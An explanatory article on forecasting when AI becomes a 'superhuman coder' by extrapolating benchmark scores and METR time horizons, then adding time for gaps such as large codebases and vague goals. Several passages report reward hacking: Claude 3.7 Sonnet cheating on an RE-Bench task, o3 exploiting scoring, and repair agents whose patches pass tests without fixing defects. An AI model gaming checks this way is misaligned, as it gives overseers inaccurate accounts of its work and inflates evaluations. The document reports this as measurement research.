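# Benchmarks-and-gaps models: forecasting AI by adding time for what benchmarks miss

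## Background: why a top benchmark score does not date a milestone

A benchmarks-and-gaps model forecasts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a milestone of practical ability. The forecaster estimates when AI systems will reach the top of a relevant test, then adds time for the abilities that the test leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built the best-known model of this kind with the forecasting company FutureSearch. It estimates when an AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. They published it in *Timelines Forecast* in April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes very fast within a few years.

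Benchmarks-and-gaps models add time because an AI can match experts on an eight-hour programming test and still be unable to do an engineer's job. The test comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and a program computes the score. An engineer rarely works under these conditions. The codebase may have half a million lines, colleagues' projects depend on the result, and whoever asked for the work may have only a vague idea of what it should deliver.

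A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so the scores of successive AI systems are comparable. A forecaster can extrapolate these scores by plotting the best score so far against the date, fitting a curve and reading off when the curve will cross a chosen level. This assumes that progress will keep following the curve. Even if it does, the result is only the date of a score. To treat it as the date of an ability, the forecaster must also assume that a system with that score could do the wider kind of work the tasks are meant to represent. The second assumption is doubtful because designers need tasks that a newcomer to the project can start without background knowledge and that, usually, a computer can grade.

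Familiarity with a project can by itself make a large difference to how long a task takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used five real problems from the internal code of their own organization, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A repair that takes an insider 20 minutes could therefore be as hard for an AI as a test task of two to six hours. The sample was small, with five problems and three AI models, but the effect was large.

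AI companies report similarly uneven results on their own work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models).

The length of the delay between a top score and a real ability is still uncertain. It could be only months if the training that raises test scores also improves the missing abilities. But there is some reason to expect a longer delay. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable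 Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### Time horizons

Scores on different benchmarks have no common unit, and AI systems now reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years. Kwa and colleagues wanted a measure that would cover models from the weak ones of 2019 to those of 2025, so they chose human working time. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

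The researchers put together 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, and the longest take about 30 hours. A few come from RE-Bench, the set of research engineering problems that the benchmarks-and-gaps model also relies on. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks. The researchers usually defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, but they estimated it for 21 tasks. They then ran each AI model, generally eight times per task, and recorded how often it succeeded.

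For each AI model they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* the probability that the AI succeeds at it. The fit supplies the other two numbers. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β governs how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve: setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

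$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the best in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The ratio of roughly four means that β was close to 1, so the odds of success were about *h* divided by *t*. The curve therefore gave the model about a 20% chance on a four-hour task and 11% on an eight-hour one. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a forecaster who needs reliable work.

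Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon grew almost exponentially, doubling about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about 104 days, but there were few of them.

Kwa and colleagues also worked out which errors would matter most if someone extrapolated the trend. OpenAI's model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take eight doublings, which is 4.8 years at 218 days each. If every measured horizon is twice what it should be, the forecast slips by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time is really twice as long, the forecast slips by 4.8 years.

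The doubling time is a more robust measurement than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a steady doubling time does not mean that each doubling is equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models such as GPT-4 had horizons of 5 to 30 minutes, so some of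 the growth that followed may have been relatively easy to achieve.

An AI with a two-hour time horizon has about even odds of success across tasks that take people two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The odds also vary from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could take over whole jobs, because its human test-takers resemble new hires or freelancers, its tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score.

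The 2025 figures are out of date. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few sufficiently hard tasks left. METR has since added longer tasks, and the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), was published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

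How much of this applies to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on the METR scale with horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-scale figures from the models' scores on another index and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Such a ratio can still be converted into a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take three years at the pace METR found in 2025 and a year and a half at the recent pace. This assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as those on the benchmark, and Naam argues that they grow much more slowly.

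### The superhuman coder

A forecaster needs an exact endpoint to add up such delays. Lifland and Jurkovic chose what they call a *superhuman coder* (SC). An AI system counts as one if an AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer it employs. Each copy must, on average, do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 copies, each finishing in a day what would take its best engineer a month. Speed here means how quickly a copy finishes tasks, so it need not write or "think" 30 times as fast as a person. The system must also handle coding in every human researcher's specialty, so being excellent at only a few kinds of program is not enough. The forecast is for when the leading company has such a system internally, whether or not it has released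 it to the public.

The definition covers carrying out experiments but not coming up with them or deciding which deserve priority, abilities that AI researchers often call research taste. Lifland and Jurkovic expect that the first SC would have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they do not require it. Some AI companies now divide their work in the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of the company's own use of agents, describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI calls the system a research intern, which is a much lower bar than an SC.

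The forecasters picked this milestone mainly because they expect overall AI progress to speed up substantially once a company has an SC, which could turn ideas into working experiments far faster. Their companion forecast of how quickly AI would then improve starts from this milestone. The size of the speedup is uncertain because faster coding leaves other limits in place. OpenAI cautions that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments.

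Coding also has the advantage of existing benchmarks with human results for comparison. Taste is much harder to test. Newsroom America reports that when METR had AI models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

### The forecast of April 2025

Lifland is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Jurkovic co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper, and Lifland gave substantial feedback on its draft, so some of the same people contributed to both the forecast and the measurements. FutureSearch contributed the judgments of three professional forecasters.

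Their benchmarks-and-gaps model, published in April 2025, has two steps. The forecasters first estimate when an AI will *saturate* RE-Bench, meaning reach a score they chose in advance as its practical maximum. They expect an AI at that level to fall short of an SC, so they then list the *gaps* that would remain, such as the inability to handle very large codebases or to work without ready-made tests, and estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 rate would close each one. The sum of those months, shortened to allow for AI speeding up its own development, makes up most of the time between saturation and the SC. Each forecaster thought the SC equally likely to arrive before or after their median date, which was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

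All the forecasters used the same structure, so the five years between the earliest and latest medians come from different judgments about its inputs. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. They considered this unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The dates also assume that no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption interferes.

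The benchmarks-and-gaps model was published alongside a simpler one, the *time-horizon extension* model, which doesn't use RE-Bench or the list of gaps. It continues METR's trend until the horizon reaches the length that an SC would need. Lifland set that length very high, partly to allow for how tidy METR's tasks are. In April 2025 this model gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The two models' similar results support each other less than they seem to, because the largest gap in both men's benchmarks-and-gaps estimates, the one for long tasks, also depends on how fast time horizons double.

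## Saturation: choosing a top score and forecasting its date

The benchmarks-and-gaps model starts with the date when an AI saturates RE-Bench. To estimate that date, the forecasters had to choose which score counted as saturation and judge how soon an AI would reach it. They could not settle either question from the scores available in April 2025, and they later agreed with a critic that this step could be left out of the model.

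### How RE-Bench works

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced in November 2024, consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research engineering. In each task, the participant receives working code and tries to improve its performance as much as possible. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further for a particular use). Another is to write a faster GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip.

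The raw results come in different units, so METR converts them to a common scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the starting code scores 0, a solution by human experts scores 1, and the benchmark score is the average across tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of one of the company's models, reports that the starting version of the fine-tuning script takes 300 seconds and the experts' version takes 94. A version that runs in less than 94 seconds scores above 1, so scores can keep rising after AI systems match the experts.

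Because the scoring is continuous, no task has a natural length. METR's human participants worked for up to eight hours, and Lifland and Jurkovic give their median score as 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI at the time of their forecast, scored about 0.6 with up to 16 hours per task, slightly below the median human score after eight hours.

The AI's score also depended on *best-of-K*, a method in which a model attempts a task K times and only its best attempt counts. In most RE-Bench tasks, human participants can check their score as they work, so they can also try several versions and keep the best one, which makes the method less generous to the AI than it may seem.

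The forecasters left out two of the seven tasks. One was the Scaling Law Experiment, where a model could do well by luck. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the participant cannot see the score in this task, so an AI with 16 answers would not know which to submit. Counting only the best would reward a lucky guess. The other was Restricted MLM Architecture, which limits the operations a participant may use to build a language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR had not found instructions that made the model attempt the task honestly.

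### Why 1.5 counts as the top

A test that counts correct answers has a maximum score of 100%, but RE-Bench has no such limit, since nobody knows exactly how fast a script could run. METR's researchers had estimated a range for the highest achievable score on each task. Lifland and Jurkovic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, which gave 1.67, and chose 1.5 as the saturation score to make sure an AI could reach it.

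The average hides large differences between tasks, whose midpoints run from about 1.2 to 2.3. Four of the seven are below 1.5, so an AI that did as well as possible on those four would still need scores well above 1.5 on the others. The average also covers all seven tasks, including the two the forecasters had dropped.

A score of 1.5 is higher than about 95% of the human runs, and the forecasters estimated that the best human would average roughly that. Averaging 1.5 is harder than reaching it once, because a single run can benefit from luck or from a task that allows unusually high scores.

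Saturation must also meet conditions that Lifland and Jurkovic took from a public survey of AI forecasts for 2025. The AI may use tools and repeated attempts, but it may not have a systematic advantage over the human participants, such as internet access that they lacked. Its computing power also may not cost more than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well. Without this cost limit, a company might reach a score of 1.5 by paying for a huge number of attempts, which would be weak evidence that the AI could replace an engineer at a reasonable price.

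The forecasters' best guess was that an AI meeting this standard would still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, but could sometimes do several hours of work with little help.

### The logistic fit

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly while AI systems fail at almost everything, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. The forecasters assumed that RE-Bench would follow this pattern and fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time:

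$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *y* is the best score at date *t*, and *L* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The number *k* controls how fast the score rises. At the date *t*₀, the score is half of *L* and its growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. The formula has a lower bound of 0, as the forecasters assumed.

They did not estimate *L* from the scores. Instead they assumed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Setting *y* to 1.5 and solving for the date gives

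$$t_{1.5} = t_0 + \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{1.5}{L - 1.5}$$

The result was a saturation date sometime in 2026.

The forecasters had to assume a ceiling because scores from before the bend contain almost no information about it. This is easier to see after turning the formula upside down:

$$\frac{1}{y} = \frac{1}{L} + A\,e^{-kt}, \qquad A = \frac{e^{k t_0}}{L}$$

The ceiling appears by itself only in the term 1/*L*. When scores are low, 1/*y* is large and the exponential term accounts for nearly all of it, so changing the ceiling has very little effect on the curve, provided that *t*₀ changes to keep *A* the same. The table compares two curves with the same *A* and *k* but ceilings of 2.0 and 1.4. Each row gives their scores on the same date.

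| Score if the ceiling is 2.0 | Score if the ceiling is 1.4 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.098 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1.50 | 1.14 |

In April 2025 the record was about 0.6, which is before the bend on both curves. The curves differ by only 0.07 there, and small adjustments to *k* and *A* would bring them closer. A handful of noisy scores isn't enough to distinguish between them, even though only the higher curve reaches saturation.

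A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal made this point in a long June 2025 critique of the forecast. Titotal fitted a logistic curve to the same scores without fixing the ceiling in advance, and in the best fit, RE-Bench scores were already close to their maximum. Taken literally, this means no AI will ever reach 1.5. Titotal did not believe that, but offered it as evidence that the scores could not support an extrapolation.

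The forecasters replied that it is often reasonable to set part of a statistical model by judgment. They had based the ceiling on METR's estimates and on what people had already achieved. This answers part of the objection, because it would have been a mistake to ignore the human scores. One human run in ten had scored above roughly 1.22, so the tasks themselves could not impose a ceiling near 0.6.

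But the same information does not support a ceiling as high as 2.0. METR's estimates average 1.67, and even Epoch AI's figure for the theoretical maximum, which uses a higher estimate for every task, is 1.82. Lifland and Jurkovic found that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the forecast saturation date by around half a year, and the effect grows as the ceiling gets closer to 1.5. A ceiling of 1.67 instead of 2.0 would therefore have delayed the forecast date by more than half a year.

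The forecasters originally described the forecast as not very sensitive to the upper bound. Titotal objected that they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, all well above the saturation score, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 the benchmark would never reach saturation. In December 2025 the forecasters added that their statement applied within the range they had tested.

### The dates the forecasters entered

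The simulation used each forecaster's 80% interval for the saturation date (their 10th to 90th percentile), not the date from the logistic fit. Lifland and FutureSearch gave September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave August 2025 to November 2026. The simulation treated the time until saturation as *lognormal*, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the time is always positive and can occasionally be very long. The intervals imply a median around the end of 2025 for Jurkovic and about a year later for Lifland and FutureSearch.

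Titotal found this by reading the code, which contained no calculation based on RE-Bench scores. Titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving the saturation dates out of their write-up, but withdrew this after they pointed out the table of intervals. Titotal still maintained that most readers would think the fitted curve was used to calculate the result. The forecasters agreed that they should have been clearer and added a sentence saying that the fit informed their dates without determining them. They also noted that their individual dates differed, which could not have happened if everyone had used the output of the same curve.

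Adjusting a trend by judgment is normal in forecasting, and Lifland had good reason to make his interval much wider than the fit's own 80% interval. The fit's interval reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, not the possibility that the scores were noisy or that progress would not follow a logistic curve. Lifland and Jurkovic said that it did not represent their actual uncertainty.

Jurkovic's interval is harder to explain. The write-up's one reason for departing from the curve is that METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025, so the curve was probably a little too fast. That should put saturation later than the curve implies, but Jurkovic's median is earlier.

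The difference matters because the model adds its gaps only after saturation. If a simulation run puts saturation in 2030, it cannot forecast a superhuman coder much earlier, however small the gaps are. Lifland's interval allows many such runs, while Jurkovic's allows hardly any.

### Whether the model needed a saturation date

Titotal also argued that the saturation step was redundant. Once RE-Bench is saturated, the model extrapolates the time horizon until it is long enough for large coding projects. METR had already measured the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the forecasters could have started from a known value. Because they started at saturation instead, they had to guess the time horizon on an unknown future date, how fast it would be doubling by then and how much AI would be speeding up research.

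RE-Bench did not provide independent evidence either, because its tasks are among those that Kwa and colleagues used to measure time horizons. They counted each one as an eight-hour task, which an AI passes if it matches the human participants' average score. An AI that does better on RE-Bench therefore also tends to get a slightly longer measured time horizon.

The forecasters basically agreed that the step had little point. They said it was largely a result of time pressure, and they left RE-Bench out of their next model. They had also assumed that time horizons would be doubling faster by the time of saturation, partly because growth might accelerate. They conceded that they had wrongly applied this faster rate even to simulation runs in which growth was not supposed to accelerate, but they thought that correcting this would have changed the results only slightly.

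A saturation score has the advantage of describing an AI with fairly definite abilities, which gives the forecaster a starting point for listing what is still missing. Wijk and colleagues named four kinds of difference between saturating RE-Bench and doing real AI research. But a chosen time horizon could serve the same purpose, and METR was already tracking time horizons across many more tasks.

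### RE-Bench scores since the forecast

Scores rose quickly in 2025. The survey that supplied the conditions for saturation also asked its 421 participants to predict the best RE-Bench score at the end of the year. Their median answer was 1.1, and Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on five of the seven tasks. The actual best score may have been higher, since nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 for the survey. An earlier paper had predicted that AI would not reach 1 until 2027, which Lifland and Jurkovic correctly considered too conservative.

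Google DeepMind's own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 1.04. In February 2026 it reported 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more computation for reasoning. On the fine-tuning script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time to 47 seconds, half that of the experts' version. A logistic curve through 1.04 in November and 1.27 in February would reach 1.5 around the middle of 2026, whether the ceiling is 2.0 or 1.67. These scores are consistent with the forecasters' curve, but two points are very weak evidence, and some of the improvement may come from Deep Think rather than from a better underlying model.

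They measure different things, however. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind allowed 16 two-hour attempts at each task, or 32 hours in total, whereas the forecasters' data were based on 16 hours. The company also left out different tasks. It dropped two that require internet access and kept the Scaling Law Experiment, for which it averaged all the attempts instead of taking the best. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the previous Gemini models on the Scaling Law Experiment and the fine-tuning script, but about the same on the other three tasks. Much of the rise in its average therefore came from a task that the forecasters had excluded.

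It is unclear whether an AI has reached 1.5 under the forecasters' conditions. The score of 1.27 that Google DeepMind published is below the threshold, but AI systems have improved considerably since February 2026 and a later one may well have passed it. The cost condition is also hard to check, because Google DeepMind didn't say how the cost of the runs compared with human wages. It is therefore also unclear whether saturation came within Jurkovic's interval, which ended in November 2026. Lifland's interval runs for another four years.

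Cheating makes high scores harder to interpret. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR found that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the way a task was scored instead of doing the intended work. Evaluators can discard such attempts only if they notice them. This is a particular problem near the top of the scale, where an unusually good score could come from either a real advance or an exploit.

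The pass-or-fail version of RE-Bench that METR uses for time horizons is now close to its limit, so further progress will hardly show up in it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a collection of results from METR's published logs, reports a success rate of 97% across the seven tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.5. A pass requires only the average human score, so these results do not show whether Opus 4.6 would reach 1.5.

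Google DeepMind was still using RE-Bench in early 2026, but as an early warning, a more modest purpose than forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive. Because the tasks cover only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, the company takes a low score as a sign that a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. A high score would not show that a model is likely to do so. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 but still remained below the level at which the company would raise an alert.

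## What counts as a gap

An AI that saturates RE-Bench is very good at improving small programs that already work. Coding at an AI company also involves working out what a program should do and getting it to run alongside everyone else's.

Lifland and Jurkovic divide the AI progress needed beyond the benchmark into *gaps*, each running from one defined milestone of ability to the next, harder one. Most of their milestones are worded as "same as above, but" followed by one new difficulty. For example, the feedback-loops milestone requires an AI to do everything the previous milestone required, but without ready-made tests and with only a vague description of what the project should deliver. A forecaster therefore has to define both milestones before estimating the size of the gap between them.

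### The seven milestones

All the milestones concern software projects for AI research. The table lists them in the order an AI has to reach them, starting from RE-Bench saturation.

| Gap | What the AI can do once it has closed the gap |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take people about a month, changing up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and tests |
| Engineering complexity | Do this when the project changes more than 20,000 lines, in files that total more than 500,000 |
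| Feedback loops | Same as above, but without tests and with only a vague description of the goal |
| Parallel projects | Same as above, but on separate projects whose codebases depend on one another |
| Specialization | Same as above, but on the exact projects that leading AI companies pursue |
| Cost and speed | Same as above, but 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as there are human engineers |
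| Other | Everything else that a superhuman coder (SC) must be able to do |

The first four gaps are the differences between RE-Bench and real research that Wijk and colleagues named in their paper. Lifland and Jurkovic added the other three. They included specialization because RE-Bench tasks require little background knowledge. Cost and speed follow from the definition of an SC. Until the sixth milestone, the AI only has to match a human engineer's cost and speed, with 80% reliability.

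The seventh gap covers whatever the forecasters failed to think of. Its milestone is the SC itself, so the list ends there even if the first six gaps leave something out. The earlier milestones are specific enough for an evaluator to check, at least in principle. No benchmark could check them in April 2025, and the forecasters expected AI to have saturated all the relevant benchmarks by the time it mattered whether AI had reached the milestones.

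"One new difficulty" is a simplification, because later milestones hold most difficulties at the level an AI has already reached but let the time horizon rise. A vaguer task usually takes longer, since a person has to find out what the client wants. The forecasters guess that closing the later gaps would raise the horizon from about one month to about six months. Schwarz, who worked on the forecast for FutureSearch, also notes that each gap involves longer time horizons.

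### Why the milestones must get harder

Adding up the time needed for each missing ability can easily count the same time twice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after saturation AI needs 10 months of progress to handle large codebases and 12 months to handle vague instructions. If companies work on both problems at once, and an AI with both abilities can combine them, it will be ready after 12 months, whereas adding the two figures gives 22.

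Ordered milestones avoid this. The first is now "can handle large codebases", which takes 10 months, and the second is "same as above, but with vague instructions", which takes 2 more. If vague instructions came first, that gap would be 12 months and the large-codebase gap would be zero. The total is 12 months in either order, but the size of each gap depends on its place in the list, so a forecaster has to estimate how much longer an ability would take once the earlier gaps have closed.

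The same reasoning works for any number of milestones. Let $P_i$ be the total amount of AI progress up to the moment when an AI first reaches milestone *i*, with saturation as milestone 0. The gaps then add up to the whole distance:

$$(P_1-P_0)+(P_2-P_1)+\dots+(P_7-P_6)=P_7-P_0$$

Every intermediate milestone cancels out when the gaps are added, so a forecaster can merge neighboring gaps without changing the total. Schwarz does this in a shorter account of the forecast, which combines parallel projects, specialization, and cost and speed into a single milestone.

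The equation would hold even if an AI reached the milestones out of order, but some of the differences would then be negative. The forecasters rule this out by defining each milestone as strictly harder than the one before, so any AI that reaches the fourth has also reached the third. They need this because they describe most of the gaps with lognormal distributions, which allow only positive values. However, a gap can still be zero if one new AI model reaches two milestones on the same day.

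Specialization fits the pattern least well. Its milestone involves a different kind of project, but not clearly a harder one, and Jurkovic thinks AI systems will probably be best at work relevant to AI research. A company could train an AI so heavily on its own projects that the AI could handle them before it could handle similar projects elsewhere. The AI would then reach the milestones out of order, unless the forecaster also requires it to pass the more general test, which the company may not care about.

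### Months of progress at the 2024 rate

The forecasters measure gaps in *2024-months*. One 2024-month is the amount of AI progress made in one month at the 2024 rate. This separates two questions that a forecast in ordinary months would run together: how much progress an ability needs, and how fast progress will be at the time. If *v*(*t*) is the speed of AI progress compared with 2024, a gap of size *g* that opens at date *s* closes after a time Δ such that

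$$\int_{s}^{s+\Delta} v(t)\,dt = g$$

At a constant speed, this is Δ = *g*/*v*. A gap of twelve 2024-months would take eight calendar months if progress were 1.5 times as fast as in 2024, and two years if it were half as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic expect AI assistance to speed up research, but they also assume that the growth of computing power will halve from 2029, since investment cannot keep rising at the same rate.

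Some gaps are easier to measure in 2024-months than others. There are records of how much time horizons and prices changed in 2024, so a forecaster can compare the required change with the change in a typical month. Almost nobody measured progress on month-long projects with vague goals, so an estimate for such a gap is a judgment about how long the research would take at the 2024 pace. The forecasters say they estimated these gaps much less rigorously.

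The model uses "month" to measure both task length and calendar time. A one-month task takes a person 160 hours of work, regardless of how many months of AI progress it will take before an AI can do it.

### Ability and adoption

The forecast is for when one company develops an SC internally. Banks, hospitals and government departments may take years to start using AI for work it can already do, but this *adoption lag* isn't part of any gap. Lifland and Jurkovic mention it as an example of a separate slowdown that a forecaster could add after summing the gaps, though they give no figure.

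The definition of an SC concerns what the company *could* run on 5% of its computing budget, so an AI would qualify even if the company's own managers did not yet trust it enough to use it on important projects. But it would do little to speed up research until they did, which matters to anyone using the milestone to predict faster AI progress.

The two kinds of delay can look the same. An AI agent may fail at a project because nobody gave it the right files, or because it had the files but misunderstood what a colleague needed. Only the second failure is evidence of a gap. A reasonable test is to give the AI the files, permissions and information that a new employee would get, and see what it still can't do.

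### Hard cases

The cases that follow are thought experiments, although some have partial counterparts in real evaluations.

Suppose an AI can already handle enormous codebases on the day it saturates RE-Bench, but fails at most month-long projects. It has not reached the engineering-complexity milestone, because that milestone includes month-long projects. As soon as it learns to do them, it will reach the month-long-project and engineering-complexity milestones together. Strict ordering handles this case correctly as long as the forecaster makes the second gap very small, since a lognormal distribution can't make it exactly zero.

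At the start of the list, however, the time-horizon milestone doesn't require a RE-Bench score, so an AI could reach it before scoring 1.5. Faults in a benchmark make this more likely. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Of 138 tasks that a leading model did not consistently solve, 59.4% had material faults in the tests or the problem description. An AI that fails such tasks may keep improving at other tasks while its score stays below the maximum.

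A forecaster who expects late saturation should therefore expect AI to have covered more of the remaining distance by then. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal argues that Lifland's inputs don't reflect this, and that the simulation looks as if AI progress will freeze for two years and then resume. "Freeze" is too strong, because Lifland's median inputs still take the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to about two and a half hours in roughly 1.8 years, or one doubling every six or seven months. But Lifland put the doubling time at 4.5 months in early 2025 and, once saturation is reached, at about three months, so the inputs do imply an odd slowdown followed by a sudden acceleration.

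A new training method might teach AI to pursue a goal for months and produce a model that can also handle vague instructions and several interacting projects. In that case, the feedback-loops gap lasts until the method arrives, the parallel-projects gap is zero, and adding the gaps in order still gives the right total. But a forecaster might estimate each gap as if it needed its own breakthrough. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to avoid this, and made the parallel-projects gap small because it overlaps with earlier ones.

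Such an advance is plausible. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalls that when they began writing *AI 2027*, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, felt that AI was already very good at most things other than *long-horizon agency*, the ability to keep making progress over many steps. Kokotajlo thought that training for this was the main thing left to do. If he was right, several gaps have largely the same cause. The simulation allows for related difficulties by making the gap sizes positively correlated, but this describes a shared breakthrough poorly. A late breakthrough makes the first gap long but leaves the next at zero, whereas positive correlation tends to make both long.

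Strict ordering is no help if current methods can never close one of the gaps. Imagine that no amount of today's kind of training produces an AI that can work out what a vague request calls for. The milestones are still in the right order, but the AI never reaches the third or any that follow. A lognormal cannot represent this, because it gives every gap a finite size with certainty, however long its upper tail. A forecaster could add a separate probability *q* that the gap never closes:

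$$\Pr(\text{gap closes within } x \text{ 2024-months}) = (1-q)\,F(x)$$

Here *F* is the lognormal probability that the gap's size is at most *x*. If *q* is above 10%, the gap has no finite 90th percentile, so the forecaster cannot accurately specify the 80% interval that the model requires. A very long upper tail is an acceptable substitute if the question is only whether an SC will arrive by, say, 2035, but it is misleading if the question is whether one will ever arrive.

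Titotal sketches a future of this kind, in which time horizons level off at 10 hours and no AI ever becomes an SC. The 10-hour limit was arbitrary, titotal did not endorse the curve, and AI has since passed 10 hours. There could still be a limit at a longer horizon. Schwarz suggests that changes to very large codebases may require new training methods, and FutureSearch allowed extra time for this. Adding time is reasonable if the new methods are likely to come eventually. But a 2024-month is then an awkward unit, because the gap depends on when someone has the right idea, and a year of ordinary progress may not bring that idea any closer.

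Finally, suppose that a company trains a model on hundreds of problems similar to those in RE-Bench. The model scores 1.5 on the benchmark in January 2026 instead of January 2027, but is no better at anything else. The SC arrives on the same date as before, so the gap between saturation and the SC has grown by a year of progress. The milestones still come in the same order, but a forecast that keeps the old gap estimates will predict the SC about a year too early.

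Researchers can make this mistake unintentionally. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) warns that academic teams often lack the resources to run many benchmarks and may mistake a gain on one for a general improvement. A system can also score well when its work is wrong. The 24 cases in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) include AI systems for repairing software, whose patches frequently pass the available tests without fixing the underlying defect.

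Comparing a familiar benchmark with a newer one gives a rough idea of how inflated the older benchmark's scores are. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 95% on SWE-bench Verified but 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, whose designers tried to keep its tasks out of training data. Claude Opus 4.8 falls from 88.6% to 69.2%. The review treats the difference as a measure of inflation, but SWE-Bench Pro is also harder by design, so inflation can explain only part of it. If a score jumps on one benchmark but barely moves on similar ones, a forecaster should lengthen the first gap before moving the date of the SC.

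## Gaps estimated from trends: long tasks, large codebases, cost and speed

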